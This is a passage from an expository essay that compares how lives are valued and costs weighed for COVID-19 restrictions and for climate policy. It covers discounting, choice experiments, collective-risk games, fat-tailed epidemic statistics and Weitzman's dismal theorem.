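The lives that a lockdown saves are mostly saved within months. On Bressler's figures, the deaths from a tonne emitted in 2020 come on average about 60 years later. Economists usually give future benefits less weight, a practice called discounting. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years, at a discount rate *r*, is worth

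*B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

today. One reason is that money can earn a return in the meantime. Another is that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and future people will probably be richer. A more disputed reason is that people simply prefer benefits sooner. That may explain how someone plans their own spending, but it is a poor reason to care less about a person who will die in 2080.

VSL also rises with income. The OECD's reviewers recommend increasing it in line with economic growth and then discounting it. The table starts from their world value of $2.7 million and assumes incomes grow by 2 percent a year.

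| Discount rate | Value today of preventing a death next year | Value today of preventing a death in 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.7 million | $4.9 million |
| 3% | $2.7 million | $1.5 million |
| 5% | $2.6 million | $0.47 million |
| 7% | $2.6 million | $0.15 million |

Raising the discount rate from 1 to 7 percent hardly changes the value of preventing a pandemic death, but it cuts the value of preventing a climate death by 97 percent. If deaths are the only harm counted, a climate measure that costs $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or $440,000 per death prevented, is well worth it at 3 percent, barely worth it at 5 percent and not worth it at 7 percent. When Thunström and colleagues wrote, official American guidance recommended using both 3 and 7 percent.

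Discounting affects pandemic studies through the costs. Thunström and colleagues counted all the lives saved in the first year, while the lost output continued for decades, so a higher discount rate made distancing look better. Over 30 years, their main estimate shows a net benefit at any discount rate, but over a long enough period the lost output would exceed the value of the lives saved. Lost schooling has the same pattern because it reduces children's earnings throughout their careers.

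Economists who estimate climate damage usually give each country its own VSL, so a death in a poor country counts for less than one in the United States. The OECD's reviewers accept that a single value for all countries may suit climate policy. The case for one is strong, because people in rich countries would otherwise put a low value on deaths that their own emissions cause.

### Is cost per death prevented the right basis?

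Unlike death tolls, cost per death prevented measures what each policy achieves for its cost. If Americans were right to pay several million dollars per life saved for distancing, they have a strong reason to pay $440,000 per life saved for cheap emission cuts. Discounting weakens that reason by reducing the thirteenfold advantage of emission cuts to about sevenfold at a 3 percent rate, but the advantage disappears only at about 7 percent.

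Childhood vaccines in poor countries beat both policies on the same test, at a little over $1,000 per death prevented on Gates's figures.

A good objection to using cost per death alone is that it ignores age, so the death of a malnourished child counts the same as that of a 90-year-old with pneumonia. Using life-years corrects this but brings back the disputes about what a year is worth.

It also ignores benefits other than preventing deaths. According to OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, deaths make up 50 to 80 percent of the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and the rest includes harms like lost crops and flooded homes. Cutting emissions can also save lives much sooner than Bressler's figure suggests. A city that closes a coal plant gets cleaner air at once, and the lives saved need almost no discounting. Restrictions also prevented illness.

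An average cost can also mislead. The first weeks of a lockdown may save lives cheaply and the last weeks at very high cost, as Miles and colleagues' range for continuing the British restrictions suggests. Governments deciding when to stop need to know the cost of another week of lockdown or of cutting another tonne of emissions.

Robinson and colleagues add that any such study should show who benefits and who bears the costs. Closures hit low-paid workers hardest and mostly protected old people. Most of the people who pay for emission cuts live in richer countries, and most of those who benefit are children or not yet born.

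Ranking measures by cost per death averted matters most when they compete for the same money, and the restrictions of 2020 and the power plants of the 2030s mostly do not. A government can reasonably judge each by whether its benefits exceed its costs. Finding that one saves lives at a lower cost does not show that the other was a mistake.

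## Surveys and experiments on how people trade risk against cost

Cost-benefit studies mostly price risk using what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. But a government that closes businesses in an epidemic is trading off other people's lives and incomes. From April 2020, researchers asked thousands of people how they would make that trade-off.

### How choices reveal an exchange rate

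Few people can say how many ruined households they would accept to prevent one death. In a discrete-choice experiment, researchers avoid that question by repeatedly asking people to choose between two packages of outcomes, with different numbers each time. Suppose someone picks a package with 3,500 more deaths because it spares 80,000 children from lasting disadvantage at school. That person gives one death less weight than the lasting disadvantage of about 23 children. Thousands of such choices let researchers estimate the average weights for a population.

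Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, collected choices from 1,009 Dutch adults on 22 April 2020, the day after Prime Minister Mark Rutte announced that most of the country's restrictions would stay. The Dutch called these restrictions an "intelligent lockdown", although they included no general stay-at-home order. Each person made nine choices between two ways of ending the restrictions. The options were described only by their effects, not by which schools or shops would reopen. The effects were deaths, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, children with lasting educational disadvantages, households losing more than 15 percent of their income for over three years, a one-off tax, and pressure on health workers.

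Chorus and colleagues assumed that each bad outcome lowers the appeal of a package in proportion to its size:

*V* = −0.572 × *D* − 0.196 × *T* − (the other five outcomes, each with its own weight)

Here *D* is deaths in tens of thousands and *T* is the tax per household in thousands of euros. The probability that a person chooses package 1 over package 2 is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*V*₂ − *V*₁))

so two equally appealing packages get half the choices each. The exchange rate is the ratio of two weights. Ten thousand deaths lower a package's appeal as much as a tax of 0.572 ÷ 0.196, or about 2.9 thousand euros, on every household. With eight million households that is about €23 billion, or €2.3 million per death. By the same method, one death weighed as much as 10 lasting physical injuries, 15 lasting mental injuries, 18 children with lasting educational disadvantages or 77 households with a long-term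 loss of income.

The Dutch road authority uses €2.61 million per death when it assesses road safety, so the respondents seem to have treated deaths in the epidemic much like other deaths. But the survey did not tell them how old the victims would be. Chorus and colleagues dropped the separate age groups in an earlier draft after government advisers said that age was not relevant to the decisions they faced. If respondents pictured victims with ten years left to live, they were valuing a year of life at €230,000, several times what the British health service would pay.

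Respondents gave a one-step rise in pressure on health workers, on a four-step scale, as much weight as 3,636 deaths. This strong concern about hospitals fits the British government's aim of keeping them from being overwhelmed. Some respondents may have expected crowded hospitals to cause deaths beyond the number stated, in which case the figure partly counts deaths twice.

### The average person hardly exists

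Chorus and colleagues found that respondents fell into three groups. About 29 percent gave weight to every factor, and this group tended to be more highly educated. About 51 percent cared mainly about deaths and pressure on hospitals. The other 20 percent strongly disliked taxes and gave no measurable weight to deaths. This last group included more older people than younger ones, and self-interest explains that poorly, because older people were the most likely to die of the virus.

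They also tested whether people find it taboo to trade lives for money, by adding a penalty to their model for any package that had both more deaths and lower taxes than its rival. About three quarters of respondents fell into groups that disliked this combination, while the rest seemed to prefer it. The evidence is weak because the model could barely separate the taboo from people's ordinary dislike of deaths and taxes. Simpler versions of the model found the aversion in only about a tenth of the sample.

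Americans were at least as divided. Reed and colleagues (2020), in *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases*, asked 5,953 adults from all 50 states to make ten choices each in May 2020. The packages differed in when nonessential businesses would reopen, how many Americans would catch the virus by the end of the year, how many households would fall into poverty and how long the economy would take to recover. The researchers found four groups:

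- 36 percent would accept hardly any extra infections for any economic gain.
- 26 percent wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, whatever the infection rate.
- 25 percent cared most about a fast recovery, and would accept up to 16 percent more of the population catching the virus to shorten it from three years to two.
- 13 percent wanted businesses open at once, even if more than 20 percent of Americans caught the virus.

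Sixteen percent of Americans is about 53 million people. At the 0.9 percent fatality ratio that Ferguson and colleagues used, a quarter of respondents were willing to accept roughly 475,000 deaths for one year of faster recovery. Many respondents probably never made that calculation, because the questions mentioned infections but not deaths.

Democrats and Republicans made more similar choices than one would expect from their politicians' arguments. About 44 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans belonged to the group that avoided extra infections, compared with 27 percent of independents. The researchers suspected that the parties disagreed less about acceptable trade-offs than about what the policies would do. *Lives or livelihoods?* provides some experimental evidence that beliefs about effects matter. Researchers told a random half of an American sample about research on the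 economic costs of shutdowns. When perceived costs fell by one standard deviation, a typical difference between two people's beliefs, the preferred shutdown grew by 13 days. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived health benefits added 11 days. So a person's support for a restriction may change even if the value they place on a life does not.

### What the restrictions themselves cost

A Portuguese experiment, *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, separated the burden of a lockdown from its economic effects. It collected 2,191 responses about the first six months of 2021. The table shows how many deaths a policy would have to prevent for the average respondent to consider each extra burden worthwhile.

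| Extra burden | Deaths prevented per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 45 rather than 25 percent of people at risk of poverty | 101 | 18,300 |
| Losing 30 rather than 10 percent of one's income | 47 | 8,500 |
| 30 rather than 10 percent of students educationally impaired | 25 | 4,500 |
| A strict lockdown rather than mild restrictions | 24 | 4,300 |

The strict lockdown was the least burdensome of the four. This matters for Allen's estimate of the burden of Canada's restrictions, which depended on how much life people would give up to avoid them. If each death prevented saves ten years of life, 4,300 deaths are 43,000 life-years, or about a day and a half for each of some ten million Portuguese. That is for six months of restrictions, so a year would equal about three days. At three days per person, the restrictions in the earlier Canadian example had to prevent only 31,000 deaths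 to make up for their burden.

The Portuguese respondents were trading other people's lives and comparing a strict lockdown with mild restrictions, not with normal life, so their answers don't show directly what Canadians would have given up. In *Subjective burden of government-imposed Covid-19 restrictions in Switzerland*, respondents made a choice about their own lives, between 12 months with masks, closed restaurants and no travel, and a period of normal life that started at 12 months and dropped to 10, then 8. Steps of two months are too large to distinguish someone who would give up three days from someone who would give up six weeks, and Allen's calculation depends on that difference.

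There is little reason to think that these exchange rates would carry over to climate change. The Dutch respondents were choosing about deaths in the Netherlands over the next eight months, not deaths in Niger in 2080. Chorus and colleagues also expected their weights to differ between countries and to change as the threat from the virus changed. If the rates did carry over, €2.3 million per death and Bressler's estimate of one death for every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide would justify spending about €520 to avoid a tonne, several times the $100 benchmark that Gates used.

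### Equal harm, unequal judgement

Maja Graso, Fan Xuan Chen and Tania Reynolds tested whether people judge the same harm differently when it comes from fighting COVID-19. In one experiment, Americans read about a police officer who abused his or her authority, either to enforce COVID-19 restrictions or to catch speeding drivers. The officer detained the same number of people to prevent the same number of deaths in both versions, according to the University of Illinois' *Efforts to combat COVID-19 perceived as morally right*. Participants wanted to punish the officer significantly more when the goal was to catch speeding drivers.

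In a New Zealand study, participants rated one of two research proposals with identical methods. One asked whether the country's attempt to eliminate COVID-19 might cause more suffering than it prevented, and the other asked the opposite. People rated the proposal that questioned elimination as less rigorous and trusted its researchers less, according to the University of Otago (2020).

The researchers concluded that people had moralised the fight against COVID-19 and so overlooked its costs. This is a good explanation of the New Zealand result, since the quality of a method doesn't depend on which answer someone hopes for. The police experiment is more open to other explanations. Infected people can infect others, so participants might reasonably have doubted that the deaths prevented were equal, even if the story said they were. Political loyalty also played a part. Compared with liberals,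 very conservative Americans were less outraged by a scientist who argued against restrictions and more outraged by one who challenged a state's decision to keep businesses open. A shared moral commitment to fighting the virus would not explain the conservatives' reactions.

Other Americans gave a lot of weight to the harms of lockdowns. The psychologist Terri Conley asked more than 1,000 people to imagine that they were in charge of public health and had to prevent one of two harms. In University of Michigan's *Americans prioritized preventing lockdown harms over COVID-19 deaths* (2025), 75 percent chose to prevent child abuse over COVID-19 deaths, 66 percent chose to prevent domestic violence, and 55 percent chose to prevent deaths caused by economic decline. The last result is close to the even split one would expect if people think a death is equally bad whatever causes it. The other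 two can't show how many cases of abuse people consider as bad as one death unless the question fixes how many children or partners suffer for each death.

Graso's and Conley's results can both be right. Participants in the police experiment judged someone who had already done harm in a good cause, while Conley's participants saw the harms side by side and had to choose. People may overlook a policy's harms until someone points them out.

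### Games with a shared catastrophe

Climate researchers have mostly studied whether people who agree that a disaster is worth preventing will pay to prevent it. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with a game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each of six players got €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability they knew from the start.

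Each player's fair share was €20. With a 90 percent risk of loss, a player who paid it in a successful group kept €20, while a player who paid nothing in a failing group kept €4 on average. Even so, only half of the ten groups reached the target. With a 50 percent risk, paying the fair share and paying nothing left players with the same amount on average, and one group in ten succeeded. With a 10 percent risk, paying nothing left players with more on average, and no group succeeded.

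Failing at 50 and 10 percent was not irrational, since the players had little or nothing to gain by paying. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because every player in those groups would have been better off if they had all paid. Players tend to wait for others to pay and realize too late that nobody will make up the difference.

People cooperate less when the reward is delayed. In a later experiment by a team led by Milinski, players cooperated well when success brought an immediate reward, less well when the reward came a few weeks later, and worst when the benefit went to future generations, according to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*. The people who pay for emission cuts are mostly in this last situation.

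In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they don't know the exact threshold for avoiding catastrophe. The great majority of groups that knew the threshold reached it, but when it could be anywhere within a wide range, most paid so little that catastrophe was certain.

In a hypothetical game, ten players each lose €20 if the group's payments fall below a threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €100 and €200, each extra euro within that range lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. That is worth 20 cents to the player who pays it and €2 to the group, so a selfish player stops paying even though the group would gain. If the range is only €145 to €155, each extra euro lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and is worth €2 to the player alone, so each player gains by paying once the others have paid enough. Paying stops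 being worthwhile for a selfish player when the range is wider than €20, the amount each player could lose.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested a prediction of this kind in the laboratory by varying the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Groups facing wide ranges almost always failed to avoid catastrophe. In earlier work, uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not affect cooperation. When the threshold is uncertain, people in these games also promise less than they propose, and then pay less than they promised.

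Better estimates of how bad climate change could be may therefore do less for cooperation than a better idea of where the dangerous thresholds are. But the games leave out the fact that much of the damage from warming grows gradually, so a country that cuts emissions does some good even if others don't follow. Most of that good goes to other countries, though, so each country still has an incentive to leave the work to others.

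Governments in 2020 had an easier problem. British ministers knew roughly how many critical care beds they had, could track hospital admissions every day, and could order people to contribute.

### Dread, delay and distorted probabilities

Psychologists offer several explanations for why the virus provoked a stronger response. The oldest is dread. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people rate a hazard as riskier when it seems uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfamiliar, and that these qualities can matter more than its death toll. Galbraith and Otto (2020), in *Climate Crisis will also be Killing 250K / year Soon*, argue that COVID-19 was instinctively frightening, with constant reports of full hospitals, while climate deaths seem to be caused by natural disasters. They also think that because warming is slow, people get used to each new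 level and it never feels like an emergency.

Strong feelings can make people ignore probabilities. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to avoid a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance of a bad outcome. The typical answers were $1 and $18 to avoid losing $20, but $7 and $10 to avoid a painful electric shock. Making the shock 99 times as likely raised the typical payment by only $3. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this effect probability neglect.

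People also distort probabilities in a more regular way. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman fitted a formula to choices between gambles:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here *p* is the true probability, *w* is the weight it gets in a decision, and γ is about 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, people would use the true probability.

| True probability of a loss | Weight in the decision |
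|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

In the formula, people give small risks too much weight and large ones too little. This could help explain why people fear a rare disaster, but not why many residents of disaster-prone areas refuse insurance even when the premium is fair or subsidised. One possible reason is that the formula describes people who know the probability and are thinking about it. In everyday life, people often treat a small risk as zero until something draws their attention to it. The theory is therefore consistent with people either overreacting to a small risk or ignoring it, so it can explain almost any response after the fact.

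People respond less to large numbers of deaths than they should. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people react to deaths similarly, the Dutch exchange rate is less reliable than it looks, because Chorus and colleagues assumed that the ten-thousandth death counts as much as the first. Their packages covered only 8,000 to 18,500 deaths, and the rate might be very different for 500 deaths or 500,000. Insensitivity to numbers might also explain why campaigners compare climate deaths with COVID-19, since "a coronavirus crisis every year" reminds people of something they lived through in a way that a rate of 73 deaths per 100,000 doesn't.

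### Is the difference in response a bias?

*Lessons for climate policy from behavioral biases towards COVID-19 and climate change* (Botzen, Duijndam and van Beukering, 2020) makes the most direct comparison. It treats both hazards as low-probability risks with severe consequences, and uses earlier research on such risks to draw lessons for climate policy. *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change* (2021) similarly argues that people rely on emotion and personal experience, which works badly when they have little experience of an extreme event.

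Both arguments rely on known biases, not on new measurements of how the same people see the two hazards. The shared label also fits badly, because by mid-March 2020 a large epidemic was likely if nobody acted, and some warming has already happened. Only the worst climate outcomes are improbable. Overweighting small probabilities therefore explains little about why governments did more against the virus.

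Incentives explain much of the difference between responses to the two risks, even without any bias. Galbraith and Otto note that a country as small as Singapore could protect its own people from the virus, whereas no country can stabilise the climate alone. At $100 a tonne, cutting emissions costs about $440,000 per death prevented worldwide. A country that would suffer 1 percent of the world's climate deaths therefore pays $44 million for each death it prevents at home. A rational government that cared only about its own citizens would refuse to pay that, but might well close schools in an epidemic. A government that seems to misunderstand the numbers may be counting only its own citizens' deaths.

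None of the experiments above offered the same people policies against both hazards with equal deaths, costs and delays, and with victims in the same places. Researchers would need such a test to separate bias from incentives. If people still paid more to stop the virus, dread would be a likely cause.

### Choosing, doing and being right

A survey respondent who chooses more deaths and lower taxes faces no consequences from that choice. Chorus and colleagues tried to make the answers matter by truthfully telling respondents that senior officials would see the results. They also cite a Swiss study on immigration, in which a choice experiment gave results close to those of a real referendum. That is encouraging evidence about how people would vote, but weaker evidence about how they would behave, since a vote, like a survey answer, is mostly about rules for everyone.

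The American researchers recognized how far people's survey answers can differ from their behaviour. Some respondents who accepted high infection rates may have planned to stay at home themselves, and some who wanted to lift the restrictions at once might still have obeyed them. The fall in shop visits in 2020 shows how much people would give up to avoid catching the virus, but it shows little about what they would give up for strangers, which is the kind of sacrifice climate policy mostly requires.

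Policy may also shape people's preferences. Filippin and Mantovani (2025) expected Italians to prioritize health over the economy the most and Americans the least, in line with how strict their governments had been, but noted that the restrictions may have influenced those preferences. If so, wide support for a closure the government has already ordered is weak evidence that people would have chosen it.

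Even a perfect measure of people's preferences would not show whether those preferences are fair. Grašo, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Refining the role of behavioural and social sciences in pandemic response post-COVID-19*, criticise researchers for treating compliance with health advice as the rational response, when people faced unequal risks and had different values. A young waiter and a retired teacher could both have reasoned well in 2020 and reached opposite conclusions about closing restaurants. Averaging their answers would not determine what one owes the other.

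The averages also leave out people who had a great deal at stake. The Dutch sample contained only adults, and their answers determined how much of children's education could be traded for lives. A climate survey would leave out more of the people affected, because most of those who would die live in other countries or have not been born.

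## Theories of catastrophic risk and present cost

Surveys and cost-benefit studies weigh a burden against the number of deaths that people expect it to prevent. Some theorists of extreme risk reject that method for both epidemics and climate change. They argue that the expected number depends mostly on disasters that have never happened, so nobody can work it out from past death tolls. If they are right, comparing two hazards by their recent deaths is a poor guide to how much a society should give up to limit either.

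### When a few disasters make the average

Adult heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Very tall people are rare, and none is tall enough to move the average much. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that only 0.13 percent of outcomes in a normal distribution lie more than three standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation measures how widely the outcomes vary).

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average death toll was 4.9 million, but the median was 76,000. Two of the 72 lie more than three standard deviations above the average, about twenty times the share that a bell curve would give. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS together caused more than four fifths of the deaths. Without the Black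 Death, the average falls to 3.0 million.

Entries in the list can also change quickly. COVID-19 is listed with 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020. WHO's later estimate of 22.1 million would make it the fifth largest of the 72.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of the list. They estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, which measures how fat the tail is. Its inverse, 0.62, is the exponent in a formula called a power law, which roughly describes how often very large epidemics occur:

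chance that the toll exceeds *x* = (200,000 ÷ *x*)^0.62

10^0.62 is about 4.2, so an epidemic ten times larger is only about four times rarer. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about 2.4 times (10 ÷ 4.2) as much to the average as the step before. The table applies the formula to epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, up to 8 billion, roughly the world's population.

| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of these epidemics | Contribution to the average toll |
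|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 2 million | 76% | 0.5 million |
| 2 million to 20 million | 18% | 1.1 million |
| 20 million to 200 million | 4.4% | 2.6 million |
| 200 million to 2 billion | 1.1% | 6.3 million |
| 2 billion to 8 billion | 0.2% | 7.5 million |

The average is about 18 million deaths, and more than three quarters of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than any on record.

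Without the limit at 8 billion deaths, the contributions would keep growing and there would be no finite average. Cirillo and Taleb therefore converted each toll to a new scale on which the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. The corrected average for epidemics above their threshold is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the sample. For all 72 epidemics, the correction raises the average from 4.9 million to about 7 million.

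To test the result, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data in which every toll could change by up to 20 percent, and another 10,000 that left out one to seven epidemics. In all of them, the tail parameter stayed above 1, the level at which the average becomes infinite. But 20 percent is a small error for these data. Their own list gives 25 to 100 million deaths for the plague of Justinian, and historians doubt even the lower part of that range. The standard error of the tail parameter is 0.52, so its true value could easily be below 1. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could yield a finite average, though they think it would still be too erratic to trust.

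### A different curve, and a patchy record

Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve and the average is finite, also fits them. The power law does about as well only for the 21 largest epidemics. Data that Corral simulated from the log-normal curve showed the same pattern, so the power law's good fit to the largest epidemics isn't evidence for it. The estimated power-law exponent also rises from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and passes 1 for the very largest, which suggests that the tail gets thinner further out.

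The record is badly incomplete. The list has one epidemic, the Black Death, for the seven centuries from about 750 to 1450, and 11 since 2008. Corral found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Leaving out a few epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for this, because the missing ones are mostly older and smaller.

This is a good objection to the power law, but it gives little reassurance about the risk. Corral calculated how many people an epidemic that had already killed a million would be expected to kill in total. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million killed 21 million on average. The log-normal curve gives 109 million, which Corral calls exaggerated, though he concludes that the risk from such a distribution can still be enormous. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "fat-tailed". Corral reserves the term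 for power laws, but in the broader sense, in which extremes dominate the average, this log-normal curve has a fat tail too.

The corrected average of 20.1 million is less reliable than the general finding. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, shows that the average depends on an arbitrary choice about epidemics that kill nearly everyone. Under the power law, about 0.14 percent of epidemics above the threshold have a toll larger than the world's population. Cirillo and Taleb's conversion places those tolls just below the total population, which alone adds about 11 million deaths to the average. Corral tried several other ways of limiting the toll and got averages from 2.7 million to 29.9 million. The data can't be used to tell which is right, because most of the models differ only for epidemics with more than about a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 has about a 1 percent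 chance of containing one.

Corral concludes that estimating the average is pointless. This also affects long-run comparisons with climate change, because a rate of 28 pandemic deaths per 100,000 people a year, which assumes one COVID-19 every ten years, is an unstable average of this kind.

### Contagion and car accidents

Cirillo and Taleb draw the policy lesson that nobody can compare deaths from contagious diseases with deaths from car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders. One crash rarely causes others, so the yearly toll from crashes is the sum of many separate events and changes slowly. But each infection can cause several more, so an epidemic's toll grows by multiplication.

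Small errors in estimating an epidemic's growth rate become large errors in estimating its toll. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that the growth rate can have a thin tail while the toll has a fat one. If infections double every five days for 60 days, they grow 4,096-fold. Doubling every six days gives 1,024-fold growth, and doubling every four days gives 32,768-fold growth. If all three speeds are equally likely, the average growth is about 12,600-fold, three times the middle figure. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the expected toll, even when the error could go either way.

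Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, criticized a comparison by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues. Ioannidis's team had calculated that in most of the worst-hit places, people under 65 ran about the same daily risk of dying from the virus as from driving between 13 and 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues dispute the arithmetic, and argue that even if it were right, it would only help individuals judge their own risk. A government also needs to know how the risk could change, and the risk from the virus can double within a week while the risk from driving stays the same.

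Last year's deaths from a virus and from road accidents can be compared, because both can be counted and the lives lost matter equally. The mistake is to treat last year's toll from the virus as a forecast.

Heat deaths, like deaths in car accidents, do not spread from person to person. The extreme risk from climate change comes instead from uncertainty about how far the planet will warm and how well societies will cope.

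### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman turned that uncertainty into a challenge to cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the result the "dismal theorem". The argument has five steps:

1. Climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, is uncertain. In 2007 the UN climate panel put it at 2 to 4.5 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C, and could not exclude much higher values. From 22 studies, Weitzman took a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 °C.
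2. Warming may also release carbon dioxide and methane from soils and permafrost, which would cause more warming. Weitzman therefore assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C, and called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".
3. Researchers have to infer how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and they have limited evidence. Even if the outcomes would follow a bell curve once the spread was known, allowing for every possible spread produces a fat tail.
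4. An extra dollar matters more to poorer people. In a standard model, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, and cutting it to a hundredth makes it worth 10,000 times as much. As consumption approaches zero, the value has no limit.
5. In the fat tail, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the chance of the disaster shrinks. Multiplying the two and adding up gives infinity, so people today should be willing to give up an unlimited amount to have something guaranteed in that future.

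The second step has a large effect because of how feedbacks work. Sensitivity is roughly

*S* = 1.2 ÷ (1 − *g*)

where *g* is the strength of all the feedbacks combined. Weitzman used an estimate that the extra releases add 0.067 to *g*. If *g* is 0.6, this raises sensitivity from 3 °C to 3.6 °C. If *g* is already 0.828, it raises sensitivity from 7 °C to about 11.5 °C. The same small addition does far more damage at the upper end.

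Nobody can spend an infinite amount, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society values its own survival, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person. If that multiple is *λ* and the chance of ruin is *q*, the standard model in step 4 implies that society would pay this share of its consumption to remove the risk:

*λq* ÷ (1 + *λq*)

| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Payment to remove a 0.5% chance of ruin | Payment to remove a 0.005% chance of ruin |
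|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 33% |

The first row roughly matches ordinary VSL estimates. The 83 percent in the second row is Weitzman's own example. The table therefore supports almost any policy, from a modest one to giving up nearly everything, depending on two numbers that nobody knows. Weitzman considered this the main lesson. He thought an economist who leaves the tail out of a climate calculation has to explain why it doesn't matter.

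### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who had built one of the best-known models of the climate and the economy, accepted the mathematics in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) but thought that it needed very strong assumptions. He objected most strongly to the unlimited value in step 4. Suppose an asteroid has a one in a hundred billion billion chance of destroying civilisation, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The theorem implies that we should pay. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

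Nordhaus also doubted the numbers in steps 1 and 2. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, but partly independent studies should together give a narrower range than a typical single study. If one researcher measures something 10 times and another 10,000 times, averaging their margins of error makes the combined result look much less precise than the better study alone. Nordhaus estimated from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice that sensitivity could not be much above 12 °C, and a firm upper limit would remove the infinity.

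Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history. Across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. Wars and swings in commodity prices were the main causes of the worst collapses. The frequency of collapses fell steeply with their depth, with an exponent of about 4 for the whole sample, compared with 0.62 for epidemics. He calculated that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if people were far more averse to risk than economists normally find.

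This evidence is weaker than it looks. For falls of more than 70 percent, the exponent drops to about 2.4 (standard error 0.75), much closer to the level at which the theorem would hold. These collapses also happened to single countries in a working world economy, where neighbours could lend, trade and take in refugees, help that would not be available if the whole world collapsed.

The theorem also leaves out policy, as Nordhaus pointed out. Like a death toll, it shows how large a danger is but not whether any measure would reduce it.

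Weitzman had anticipated the point about infinity. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by adding a limit, but the answer then depends on where they put the limit. He is right, and the table above shows how much that choice matters. Nordhaus's objection still refutes the strongest reading of the theorem, that cost-benefit analysis can't be used for the climate at all. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concludes that there is no universal rule for when such analysis applies.

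Estimates of climate sensitivity have since narrowed. In 2021 the UN climate panel kept its best estimate of 3 °C but gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a 90 percent range of 2 to 5 °C. It combined evidence from recent warming, past climates and cloud physics, a method close to the one Nordhaus had recommended. The panel's range implies roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 5 °C, compared with Weitzman's 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C. Some scientists disagree, including James Hansen, whose team argued in 2023 for a central value of about 4.8 °C.

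The narrower range makes warming of 10 or 20 °C much less plausible, but a considerable risk remains. Emissions that would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C at a sensitivity of 3 °C would warm it by roughly 5 °C at a sensitivity of 5 °C. Moderate emissions could therefore still cause about as much warming as the old high-emissions scenario. A better estimate of sensitivity also does not show how badly societies would suffer at 5 °C, which is an equally large part of Weitzman's uncertainty.

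### More than one catastrophe

Weitzman listed about half a dozen other dangers that might be comparable to catastrophic climate change, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation. He thought climate change was the most worrying, perhaps based on "little more than raw intuition". To support this view, he compared climate change with genetically modified crops and asteroids, but not with pandemics.

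If each danger justified giving up 83 percent of consumption to prevent it, a society could not afford to prevent two. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that preventing both of two catastrophes can be a mistake even when preventing either one alone would be worthwhile.

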